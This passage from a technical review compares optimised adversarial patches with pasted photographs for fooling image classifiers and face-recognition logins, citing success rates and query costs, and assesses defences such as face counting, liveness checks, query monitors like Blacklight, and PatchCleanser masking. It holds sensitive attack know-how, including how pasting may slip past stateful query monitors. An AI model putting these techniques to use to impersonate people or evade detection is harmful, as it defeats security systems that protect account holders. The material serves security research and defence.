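The best-known optimised patch is the toaster sticker by Brown and colleagues. They looked for the pattern $p$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))]$, the average log-confidence in the target class $\hat{y}$ over random images $x$, positions $l$ and transformations $t$. As before, $A$ stands for inserting the patch.

Training a patch is a loop:

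1. Pick a random photograph and a random position, size and angle.
2. Insert the current patch there and compute the model's confidence in the target class.
3. Compute the gradient of the log-confidence with respect to the patch's pixels, and change them a little in the direction that raises it.
4. Repeat with new photographs and placements.

The logarithm biases training towards patches that work in every placement. Suppose one pattern gives the target a confidence of 0.9 in nine placements out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth, while another gives 0.5 in all ten. The average log-confidence is −0.79 for the first and −0.69 for the second, so training would select the second. Because a pasting attacker needs only one good placement, they would choose the first.

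Without the averaging, an optimised patch can be very fragile. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimised patches for one image and one position near a corner, covering 2% of the picture, and allowed pixel values outside the range of a real image. The network gave the target label in 91% of cases, but moving the patch by a single pixel brought the original answer back. Patches trained instead on 100 images at random positions also worked elsewhere. With valid pixel values, patches for 14 target classes produced the target label on 74% of images not used in training.

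The choice of classes mattered a lot in that test. The baseball patch worked on 98% of banana pictures and the volcano patch on 6%. On pictures of academic gowns, the baseball patch worked 18% of the time and the other 13 patches almost never did. Karmon and colleagues suspect that a small patch works better for a target like a baseball, which the network can recognise from local detail, than for one with a large overall structure, like a volcano. Something similar may apply to pasted objects, since a shrunken volcano could look like a hill.

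### The photograph of a real toaster

Brown and colleagues compared their optimised patches with a photograph of a real toaster, inserting each at a range of sizes and at random positions in 400 random ImageNet pictures. The photograph did much worse than the patches at the same size. They published the success rates only as curves, but Karmon and colleagues put the patch size needed for about 90% success at roughly 10% of the image, if the attacker has the model's weights.

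In two later experiments, optimised patches were far more effective than pasted pieces of photographs of similar size. In *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), patches made with Brown's method covered 14% of the image and made four networks answer "toaster" in 98–100% of cases. In the SNAFUE study, pieces of target-class photographs covered about 15% of the image, and only one in ten of these pieces changed the answer on at least half of the source images. The two experiments used different networks, classes and kinds of picture.

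However, the toaster control measures success at a random position, while a pasting attacker can keep trying others, so the control is not a pasting attack. It shows that optimising the pattern helps a great deal, but is much weaker evidence on whether pasting can succeed.

Brown and colleagues also trained disguised patches, which had to stay close to a chosen starting picture:

$$\|p - p_{\text{orig}}\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

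In their example, the disguised patch looked like a tie-dye peace sign. According to Karmon and colleagues, a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to succeed about as often as an undisguised patch covering 10%. If $\epsilon$ is 0, the pattern can't change, and only the placement is left to choose. A paste is therefore the extreme case of a disguised patch, which may be one reason it often has to be large or well placed. Unlike the tie-dye pattern, though, a paste starts from a picture that already shows the target, which is an advantage.

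### Does the patch win because it stands out?

Brown and colleagues explain their patch by suggesting that training with single labels teaches a network to report the most salient item in an image. This would also explain why pasting works. An optimised patch would then be an exaggerated version of a pasted object, more salient than any real one. Karmon and colleagues noticed that many of their patches looked like miniature versions of the target class, with fur, eyes or a similar overall shape.

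Brown and colleagues predicted from this that an object detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the picture. In the elephant experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues, pasted objects rarely affected objects they didn't cover, so the prediction was roughly right for ordinary objects, but this is weak evidence about optimised patterns.

Karmon and colleagues dispute the salience explanation. They took images that a patch had caused the network to misclassify and changed the whole picture in small gradient steps until the original answer returned. Then they mapped where the changes had accumulated. If the patch dominated the network's decision, most of the changes should be inside it. In some examples the patch area changed a lot, though no more than the rest, and in others the changes mostly avoided the patch.

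This is weaker evidence than it seems. A gradient shows where a small change would have the most effect, which need not be the place that caused the error. A strong feature may hardly respond to small changes. The network also classified the same images correctly without the patch, so the patch must have caused the error. The experiment does suggest that looking for the area with the largest gradients is not a reliable way to find a patch.

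Dutta and Zhang ran a similar test on their own patches, which they designed to be inconspicuous. They used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates from gradients which areas contributed most to the network's answer. The most important point was outside the patch in 54% of images for ResNet-50, 81% for a Swin Transformer, and 70% on average over four networks. The patch covered only 14% of each image, so the most important point was still inside it about twice as often as a point chosen at random would be. This difference is partly due to placement, since the attack favours areas that mattered to the network before the patch was added.

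### Reuse against a new search

The choice between the two methods depends partly on how many images the attacker wants to alter. A patch trained on many images can be used on new ones without further search. A paste needs little computation, but the attacker has to find a placement for each new image. Bunzel and Graner needed between 1.8 and 7.7 queries per image to do this, depending on the model.

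An attacker who has the target model's weights can train a patch without sending the target any queries. Without the weights, the attacker can train the patch on other models and hope that it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues tried their patch on Demitasse, another developer's image recognition app, and it worked only when it took up a significant part of the picture.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) compared patches computed on a ResNet surrogate with patches made by querying the target, a VGG network. Each patch was 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image, and had to produce a chosen label when placed at random positions on new photographs. The surrogate patches succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases. The best query-based patches succeeded in 73%, but the search had a budget of 100,000 queries.

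With that many queries, a pasting attacker who needs 7.7 per image could alter about 13,000 images. An attacker without gradients would therefore have to reuse the same patch thousands of times before it took fewer queries per image than pasting. The patch search tested each candidate on 30 photographs at once, so the estimate favours the patch if each query covered more than one image. The two query counts also come from different models and tasks, so the calculation only gives an idea of the scale.

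A patch trained on random scenes can also work on images the attacker hasn't seen, an advantage that query counts don't measure. A paste requires the attacker to know the image in advance, because the right position depends on what else is in it. Someone who puts a sticker on a table can't know which photographs people will take of it, so a patch is the better choice there. Pasting suits an attacker who uploads a finished picture.

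### Patches made without gradients

Sparse-RS can also make a patch for a single image. It starts with a patch of randomly placed coloured squares and then repeatedly makes a random change, either to the pattern or to the position. It keeps the change if the model's scores improve. Large moves come first and small ones later, and no step computes or estimates a gradient. Croce and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet images:

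| Goal and patch size | Network | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 20 × 20 pixels (0.8% of the image) | VGG | 87.8% | 2,160 | 429 |
| Any wrong label, 20 × 20 pixels | ResNet | 79.5% | 2,808 | 438 |
| Chosen label, 40 × 40 pixels (3.2%) | VGG | 72.7% | 22,912 | 14,407 |
| Chosen label, 40 × 40 pixels | ResNet | 55.6% | 30,290 | 34,775 |

The query counts include failed attacks, which used the full budget of 10,000 queries when any wrong label would do, or 50,000 when the attack aimed for a chosen label. Another attack, which had access to gradients, reached 95–99% success for chosen labels at the same size, so working without gradients lowered the success rate.

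Sparse-RS needed thousands of times as many queries to produce a chosen label as Bunzel and Graner report for pasting against an ImageNet classifier. This is partly because Sparse-RS starts from meaningless squares and has to find a pattern that the network classifies as the target, while a pasted photograph already shows the target class. Size is probably another reason, since a pasted object covering only 3.2% of the image would often fail wherever the attacker put it.

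*GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a paste and turns it into a patch. The attack makes a classifier mistake one traffic sign for another, using only the label the model returns. It first lays a picture of the target sign over the whole original sign, then cuts pieces out of the overlay for as long as the attack keeps working. It then changes the colours of what is left.

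The goal is a small overlay that still works when the camera angle or the light changes. If $M$ marks the pixels that the overlay covers, $\delta$ is the change to them and $\tau$ is a random change of view, the attack looks for

$$\min_{\delta, M}\; \lambda\|M\|_0 - \Pr_\tau\big[f(\tau(x + M\odot\delta)) = t\big]$$

where $\|M\|_0$ counts the covered pixels and $\lambda$ determines how much size matters. The last term is the share of views in which the model gives the target label $t$. Measuring it takes many queries, normally 100, but it gives the search some guidance even though the model returns only labels, because a share such as 65 out of 100 can rise or fall a little with each change to the overlay.

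GRAPHITE ranks small squares of the overlay by how much the attack's reliability drops without them. It removes the least important squares first and keeps each cut that improves the balance between size and reliability. In the last stage, it changes the remaining pixels in random directions and uses the results to estimate a gradient, so this stage is not a gradient-free search, although GRAPHITE is a black-box attack.

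Feng and colleagues tested all 1,806 ordered pairs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign:

| Setting | Share of views that gave the target label | Share of the image covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 77.8% | 16.6% | 126,000 |
| Fewest queries | 19.9% | 11.0% | 572 |

In the second setting, the attack measured each overlay from one view and tried the squares in random order. It succeeded on 92.2% of the pairs, with an average of 566 queries per successful pair. An attack counted as successful if the target label appeared in at least one of 100 simulated views. Fooling the model in one view out of 100 is enough for an attacker who uploads a file, but it would be nearly useless on a real road.

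GRAPHITE's 566 queries also measure something different from Bunzel and Graner's 7.7. A pasting attacker stops at the first placement that meets the rules. Covering one sign completely with a picture of another usually succeeds at once, so GRAPHITE uses most of its queries to make the overlay smaller. DevoPatch likewise uses its queries to shrink a rectangle cut from a target picture.

With printed stickers from the full attack on a real stop sign, a classifier read the sign as a speed limit of 30 in 201 of 210 photographs, taken from up to 40 feet away and in three kinds of light. Triangular signs were harder to attack, partly because a round or octagonal target sign doesn't fit inside a triangle. The classifier was a small network that took images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the numbers may not apply to larger models.

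### Learning where to look on another model

An attacker can also optimise only the location, as in the sticker attack on faces. Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, tried to speed up this search with a method called DOPatch. They placed a sticker at every position on 100 faces and found that the positions that fooled one face recognition network overlapped with those that fooled others. An attacker can therefore learn good positions on a surrogate network.

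DOPatch uses a surrogate model's gradients to train a second neural network, which predicts several regions of a new face where a sticker is likely to work. It represents these regions as a mixture of five normal distributions over position and angle. The attacker then queries the target model only around those regions. One version searches with Bayesian optimisation, as Bunzel and Graner did, and another gradually shifts the regions to suit the target model.

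With FaceNet as the surrogate, the second version made four other networks misidentify 53–96% of the LFW photographs. The earlier sticker search reached 31–66% on the same four. The second version also needed fewer queries, for example 371 instead of 920 on the CosFace network.

The earlier sticker search may have had a disadvantage in this comparison. On FaceNet it succeeded on only 42% of the faces, compared with 63–76% in the original study. The query counts reported for DOPatch's Bayesian version exceed its limit of 500, which is consistent with dividing all queries, including those from failed attacks, by the number of successes. If the sticker search's average of 1,945 was calculated the same way, its failed attacks must have stopped long before the 3,600 queries that the original study allowed, or the average would have been far higher.

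DOPatch also gives some of the few results for placement alone on newer image classifiers. The pattern stayed fixed, the surrogate was an older convolutional network, and any wrong label counted:

| ImageNet classifier | Accuracy without the sticker | Accuracy with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.9% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.8% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 67.3% | 39.1% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 78.9% | 54.3% |
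| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 78.2% | 61.4% |

The two transformers trained on ImageNet were the most resistant. ViT-B/16 lost about a fifth of its correct answers, while VGG-16 lost about two-thirds. These results don't show how well a targeted paste would work on these models, because a photograph of the target, unlike most cartoon stickers, adds evidence for a particular class.

### Stickers against hats and glasses

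If only the position needs to be right, an ordinary sticker might do as well as an optimised pattern. The original sticker study by Wei and colleagues seems to support this. It compared an everyday sticker with two attacks that print an optimised pattern on a hat or on a pair of glasses. The table shows how often each caused a wrong identity on LFW photographs:

| Attack | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace |
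|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sticker, placed by search | 76.26% | 64.08% | 69.82% |
| Hat with optimised pattern | 28.85% | 10.36% | 26.66% |
| Glasses with optimised pattern | 21.21% | 10.63% | 9.83% |

However, the comparison was unfair to the hats and glasses. The search tuned the sticker's position on the target model, while the patterns for the hats and glasses came from other models and were not tuned on the target. The table therefore compares a query attack with a transfer attack. The sticker in the table was also the most successful of three on these photographs.

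Wei and colleagues considered tuning the hats and glasses by estimating gradients through queries, but rejected this as unrealistic because so many pixels would require too many queries. Results from Sparse-RS cast doubt on that reasoning. It optimised a small patch's pattern and position together, without estimating gradients, and needed a median of fewer than 450 queries on ImageNet when any wrong label counted as success. Hats and glasses might need more, but testing this looks feasible.

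In the DOPatch study, Wei and colleagues tried different patterns with the same location search. They report that cartoon stickers generally worked better than random noise or a pattern made with the LaVAN method, although no single pattern was best on all five networks. This comparison has a similar weakness, because patterns like LaVAN's are specific to the model they were trained on, so a fixed one has little reason to work well on several others. A fair test would let the attacker tune the optimised pattern on each target with as many queries as are used to position the sticker.

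### Patches that people don't notice

Patches used to be as easy to see as pasted objects, but Dutta and Zhang have made patches that most people miss. Their attack, IAP, assumes full access to the model. It first looks for an area that matters to the classifier and also has a busy texture, because people notice changes less easily there. With $J$ for a pixel's importance to the original label and $\sigma$ for the local variation in the image, the score of a possible position is

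$$G = \sum_{\text{pixels in the patch}} J\,(\sigma + \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The attack starts from the image's own pixels at the best position and changes them step by step. It penalises changes in smooth areas, and it changes red, green and blue by the same amount, so that pixels become lighter or darker but roughly keep their colour.

With a patch covering 14% of the image and "toaster" as the target, IAP succeeded on more than 99% of the images for each of four networks, two of them transformers. Inside the patch, the structural similarity to the original was between 0.90 and 0.98, compared with 0.01 or less for patches made with Brown's method.

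Even Brown's patches scored about 0.83 over the whole image, because most of the picture was unchanged. The 2022 competition's stealthiness threshold of 0.5 would therefore have accepted a conspicuous toaster sticker as well as a second face.

Dutta and Zhang also showed pairs of images to 28 people with a background in machine learning and asked which one had been altered. They identified the IAP image in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for a patch from a standard gradient attack. Participants could also answer that both images looked clean, so 4.2% doesn't mean they did worse than guessing. Nobody seems to have published the same test with pasted faces.

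The drawback of an invisible IAP patch is that it fits only one image, unlike Brown's sticker, so the attacker has to make a new one each time, as with a paste. Making one took about 19 seconds on a powerful graphics processor for the largest of the four networks. Smaller patches succeeded less often, with a rate of 72% when they covered 2% of the image.

Optimising a patch takes much more work without the model's weights. Dutta and Zhang computed patches on a ResNet-50 surrogate and then refined them with up to 12,000 queries per image. The patches caused a wrong label in 89–97% of cases on five other networks, but they did not aim for a particular label. An attacker who pastes in an object or a face can aim for a particular label without a surrogate, if a visible change is acceptable.

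## What stops a pasting attack?

Refusing photographs with more than one face would probably stop most pasting attacks on a face login, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. Hardening the 2022 competition's model did not stop the attack. Evidence about particular defences comes from tests against perturbations, optimised patches and stickers.

### Checking the image first

If a system crops a detected face and B's face decides the answer, the detector must have found at least part of B's face. The same detector can count faces, and it should then find two. Bunzel and Graner let about half of the pasted face fall outside the border, so it may get a low detection score. But if counting and recognition use the same threshold, a face that scores too low to be counted shouldn't be passed on for recognition either.

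Counting faces fails when B's face covers A's, because only one face is left. An ordinary login has no stealthiness threshold to rule out such images.

The rule would also reject honest users with a bystander or a poster behind them. That may be acceptable for a login, where people can take another picture, but not for a photo album. General image classifiers have no equivalent rule, since ordinary pictures often contain several objects.

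A liveness check addresses the case that counting misses. According to Wei and colleagues, such checks rely mainly on movement, depth or the texture of the face. A pasted image is a still photograph, so it should fail any check that requires a live recording. A living person wearing stickers may still pass, and Wei and colleagues counted a sticker attack as successful only if the face passed the liveness check.

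The liveness check also has to examine the same face that the system recognises. If person A blinks while the recognition network receives a picture of person B from elsewhere in the frame, both steps may work correctly and the login may still let A in as B.

Splicing detectors check for mismatched noise, sharpness or compression, which suggest that parts of an image come from different photographs. A pasted face should show some of these mismatches because it comes from another picture and the attacker has resized and rotated it. Soft masks remove the hard edge, which is an obvious clue. It is unknown how well a splicing detector would work on these pastes.

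The closest evidence comes from the 2025 challenge on secure face recognition, which had a track for detecting altered faces. The training examples from Tremoço and colleagues all came from attacks that compute changes to pixel values. The final test used four attacks:

- SI-FGSM, a gradient-based perturbation designed to transfer between models
- PI-FGSM, which adds computed noise in small local patches and was also in the training set
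- a change to the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible artefacts
- a grid of black lines over the face

The winning detector, a small network designed to pick up the fine traces that perturbations leave, missed 0.2% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. Team-Roma, which included both of the pasting researchers, came third. Its detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of clean images but missed 8.7% of attacked ones, largely because of the grid. It scored 0.77 on grid images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detectors scored close to 1 on most of the other attacks.

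Like the grid, a pasted face contains no computed noise, so a detector that has learned to find noise may miss it. Training a detector on pasted faces could solve this, but the challenge did not include any.

### Watching the queries

Query monitors look for a series of similar images instead of judging each image separately. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this because an attacker who searches for a small perturbation usually sends many slightly different versions of one image.

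The best-known monitor comes from Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*. It works as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the image as one long row of numbers and cut it into overlapping strips, each 50 numbers long for ImageNet pictures.
3. Turn each strip into a hash, a code that changes completely if anything in the strip changes.
4. Keep the 50 highest codes as the image's fingerprint.
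5. Flag the image if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of codes with that of any earlier image.

Blacklight detected the perturbation attacks in its tests after two to six queries, except for the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture of the target class and took up to about 40 queries to detect. When Li and colleagues rejected every flagged query, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%.

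Li and colleagues did not test Blacklight on pastes, but it might detect them early, because everything outside the pasted face stays the same from one query to the next. Suppose that two pastes in different places each change 10% of the strips. The two images then have 80% of their codes in common, and their fingerprints should share about 38 of 50 codes. Li and colleagues analysed thresholds of 25 and 40 shared codes. At 25, Blacklight would almost certainly flag the second query, but at 40 it would usually let it through.

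Even a perfect monitor of this kind can't flag the first query, because it has no earlier query to compare it with. If it rejected every later query on the same source image, only attacks that succeed on the first query would get through. If placements succeed at random, that would happen about 13% of the time for the competition's model and 56% for the ImageNet classifier, so the monitor would help a lot with the first model but only modestly with the second.

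Other monitors need a longer series of queries to detect an attack, and pasting often succeeds before then. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2019 monitor as averaging the distance from a new query to the 50 nearest earlier ones. An attack that needs two to eight queries ends long before there are 50 to compare. The paper also reports that adapting attacks to such monitors, including Blacklight, raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

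A newer monitor would probably miss even a long pasting attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a monitor that collects at least 15 similar queries, then tests whether the model's confidence scores depend on earlier ones. A search that uses earlier results to choose its next query tends to produce this dependence, whereas similar pictures from a security camera don't. On average, the method detected perturbation attacks after 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

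The pasting attack usually succeeds before the fifteenth query, and its search doesn't start using the scores until after the first 50. If the placements in those first 50 queries are random, the scores show no trend, and the monitor would treat the queries like camera pictures.

Lee and colleagues added the second test because similar images often come from legitimate users. In their ImageNet experiment, where over a quarter of the legitimate queries were camera stills, Blacklight with its standard settings wrongly flagged 42% of legitimate queries on average. After tuning, it raised no false alarms but caught only 54% of the attack queries. The new method caught all or nearly all of them, with a false alarm rate of 6%. Face logins could have the same problem, because a customer who fails to log in will probably take another, very similar selfie.

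*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) finds that, for attacks that add random noise, the more an attacker's queries differ from each other, the more false alarms a monitor raises at the same detection rate. But how different two queries are depends on how the monitor compares them. Moving a pasted face changes some pixels a great deal and most not at all, so the images before and after the move are far apart if the monitor adds up all the changes, but close together if it counts unchanged strips, as Blacklight does.

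Later monitors use more of the query history. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) maps how queries relate to each other and reports a more robust defence than Blacklight. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) look for signs that someone is generating adversarial noise, but a pasting attack doesn't generate any.

### Finding or masking the pasted picture

A defence against patches can try to find the patch and remove it. Bunzel (2024), in *Patching the Cracks*, proposes looking for regions of high entropy, which requires no training on earlier patches. Entropy measures how varied the contents of a region are. If a share $p_k$ of its pixels has brightness $k$, the usual definition is

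$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A plain wall with four equally common brightness values has an entropy of 2 bits, and a region where all 256 values are equally common has 8 bits. Optimised patches often look like colourful noise, so they tend to have high entropy. A pasted face probably has about the same entropy as the face already in the picture, so a detector that flags high-entropy regions is likely to miss the pasted face or flag both.

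Once a defender has found a patch, covering it may be enough to stop the attack. *Adversarial Patch Robustness against Occlusion* (Bunzel and Gelbing, 2025) showed that digital covers can neutralise patches optimised to fool object detectors. Covering took less computation than inpainting, which fills the area with invented content, and avoided the false detections that inpainting often causes.

Covering B's face should work too, since only A's would be left. But the defender has to know which face to cover, because covering A's by mistake would leave only B's and complete the attack.

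Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid having to find the patch. They cover different parts of the image in turn and compare the model's answers. For example, suppose that a patch makes a model label a picture of a dog "cat":

1. Cover part of the image with a blank mask and record the label. Repeat this for 36 mask positions, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is.
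2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask that led to a minority label, leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one. If every result agrees with the minority label, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let $x$ be the picture before the attack, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of masks, with 0 for hidden pixels and 1 for visible ones. If

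$$f(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

then no patch up to the planned size can change the final answer.

The proof relies on at least one mask hiding the patch, which makes the model answer "dog". The labels in step 2 therefore can't all be "cat". If "dog" is a minority label, it passes step 3, because the first mask has already hidden the patch and the model still answers "dog" under any second mask. A wrong minority label fails step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the answer to "dog". Step 4 can't return "cat", because "dog" would then have been a minority label and step 3 would have returned it.

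The guarantee doesn't depend on what the patch shows, so it applies to a photograph of a toaster as much as to an optimised pattern. The lack of a test on pasted images therefore matters less for this defence than for others.

However, the defender has to estimate the patch size in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger. With $n$ for the width of the image, $p$ for the width of the patch and $k$ for the number of masks along each side, the masks move in steps of $s$ pixels and are $m$ pixels wide:

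$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

Larger patches require larger masks, and two large masks can hide most of the picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds. Xiang and colleagues measured it for a vision transformer on ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The mask sizes follow from the formula with $k = 6$:

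| Patch | Share of the image | Width of each mask | Most that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels | 2% | 64 pixels | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 8% | 90 pixels | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 pixels | 25% | 130 pixels | 65% | 20.5% |

The faces Bunzel and Graner pasted could exceed these sizes. If a face fills 15% of the picture, enlarging it to 180% of its original width and height makes it cover 49%. With half of it outside the border, it still covers 24%, about as much as the largest patch in the table. At the smallest scale, 60%, the whole face covers about 5%.

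Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image instead of only squares, certified accuracy on a sample of 500 pictures fell from 68.2% to 49.8%. This is relevant to pasted faces because a face cut in half by the border is much taller than it is wide.

For face recognition, the guarantee almost inevitably fails, because masks that can hide a pasted face anywhere can also hide A's own face. The condition then requires the model to recognise A from the background alone. The masking procedure might still give the right answer for many pasted images, but this isn't guaranteed.

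The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly. The undefended transformer was right on 84.8% of clean ImageNet images, and the defended one was right on 83.9% when its masks were sized for a patch covering 2% of the image. The defence also takes more computing time, because it runs the model between 36 and 1,296 times on each image.

### Training on altered images

Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Wei and colleagues trained face recognition networks on pictures with stickers and then attacked them with the second of their three stickers. The table shows how often the attack caused a wrong identity on LFW photographs:

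| Network | No adversarial training | Trained on a different sticker | Trained on the same sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 76.26% | 74.18% | 60.35% |
| SphereFace | 64.08% | 61.02% | 47.29% |
| CosFace | 69.82% | 67.46% | 51.09% |

Training FaceNet on the attacker's sticker reduced its error rate by 15.91 percentage points, but the attack still worked on most faces. Training on a different sticker reduced it by only 2.08 points. With 1,000 test photographs, a difference that small could be partly chance, though the rate fell slightly for all three networks. The number of queries per success hardly changed, rising by 54 with the attacker's sticker and 7 with a different one. Wei and colleagues point out that defenders usually can't know which sticker an attacker will choose.

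These results come closest to a test on pastes, because the attack changed only the placement of an existing picture. But the stickers did not show the target, so the results may not apply to a pasted face. In a system that crops faces, training could conflict with the network's task, because labelling a crop that contains only B's face as "A" teaches the network to misidentify B. Training makes more sense for a network that receives the whole photograph, since it could learn to name the person in the middle and ignore faces at the edge.

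The 2025 challenge had a second track, for recognition systems that keep working under attack. The entry that used adversarial training came last, but this is weak evidence against the method because the system was already poor on clean images. Its equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common) was 39%, compared with 4% for the winner and 50% for guessing.

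The challenge tested impersonation only with the two noise-based attacks, SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, so the good results against impersonation don't cover visible changes such as a pasted face. Visible changes were very effective at preventing recognition. Altering the bits prevented recognition by the winning system in 82% of cases and by the next two systems in nearly all cases.

### Limiting or extending the answer

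A service can make an attacker's search harder by returning less information. Lee and colleagues note that defenders can truncate the confidence scores or add noise to them. A service could also return only labels, but this would probably not prevent a first successful attack, since the cut-outs by Diehl and colleagues worked with labels alone.

Hiding the scores could still help if the system also sets a high threshold. Suppose a login requires a confidence of 0.99 but shows the user only "accepted" or "refused". The attacker then has to find a placement that scores above 0.99 without knowing which failed attempts came close. How much longer that would take depends on how rare such placements are, and nobody has published that figure.

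For pictures of objects, a service can return several labels instead of one. Instead of using softmax, a multi-label classifier can compute each confidence separately, so that a pasted object doesn't automatically push the original one out of the answer:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Suppose a filter gives a banned object a raw score of 4 and a pasted dog a 7. With softmax and no other strong candidates, the banned object's confidence is 0.05 and the dog's is 0.95. If the filter computes each confidence separately, the banned object gets 0.98 and the dog 0.999, so the filter can still block the picture.

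This assumes that pasting in the dog leaves the banned object's score unchanged. An attacker could still cover the object, and in the elephant experiments, inserted objects sometimes affected the detection of objects they didn't touch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies PatchCleanser's masking method to multi-label classifiers and offers some protection against small patches.

A face recognition system could compare every face in a photograph with its database and return all the matches. A photo album could then list both the person originally in the photo and the person whose face was pasted in, and a login system could reject any picture containing a face that doesn't match the account holder's.
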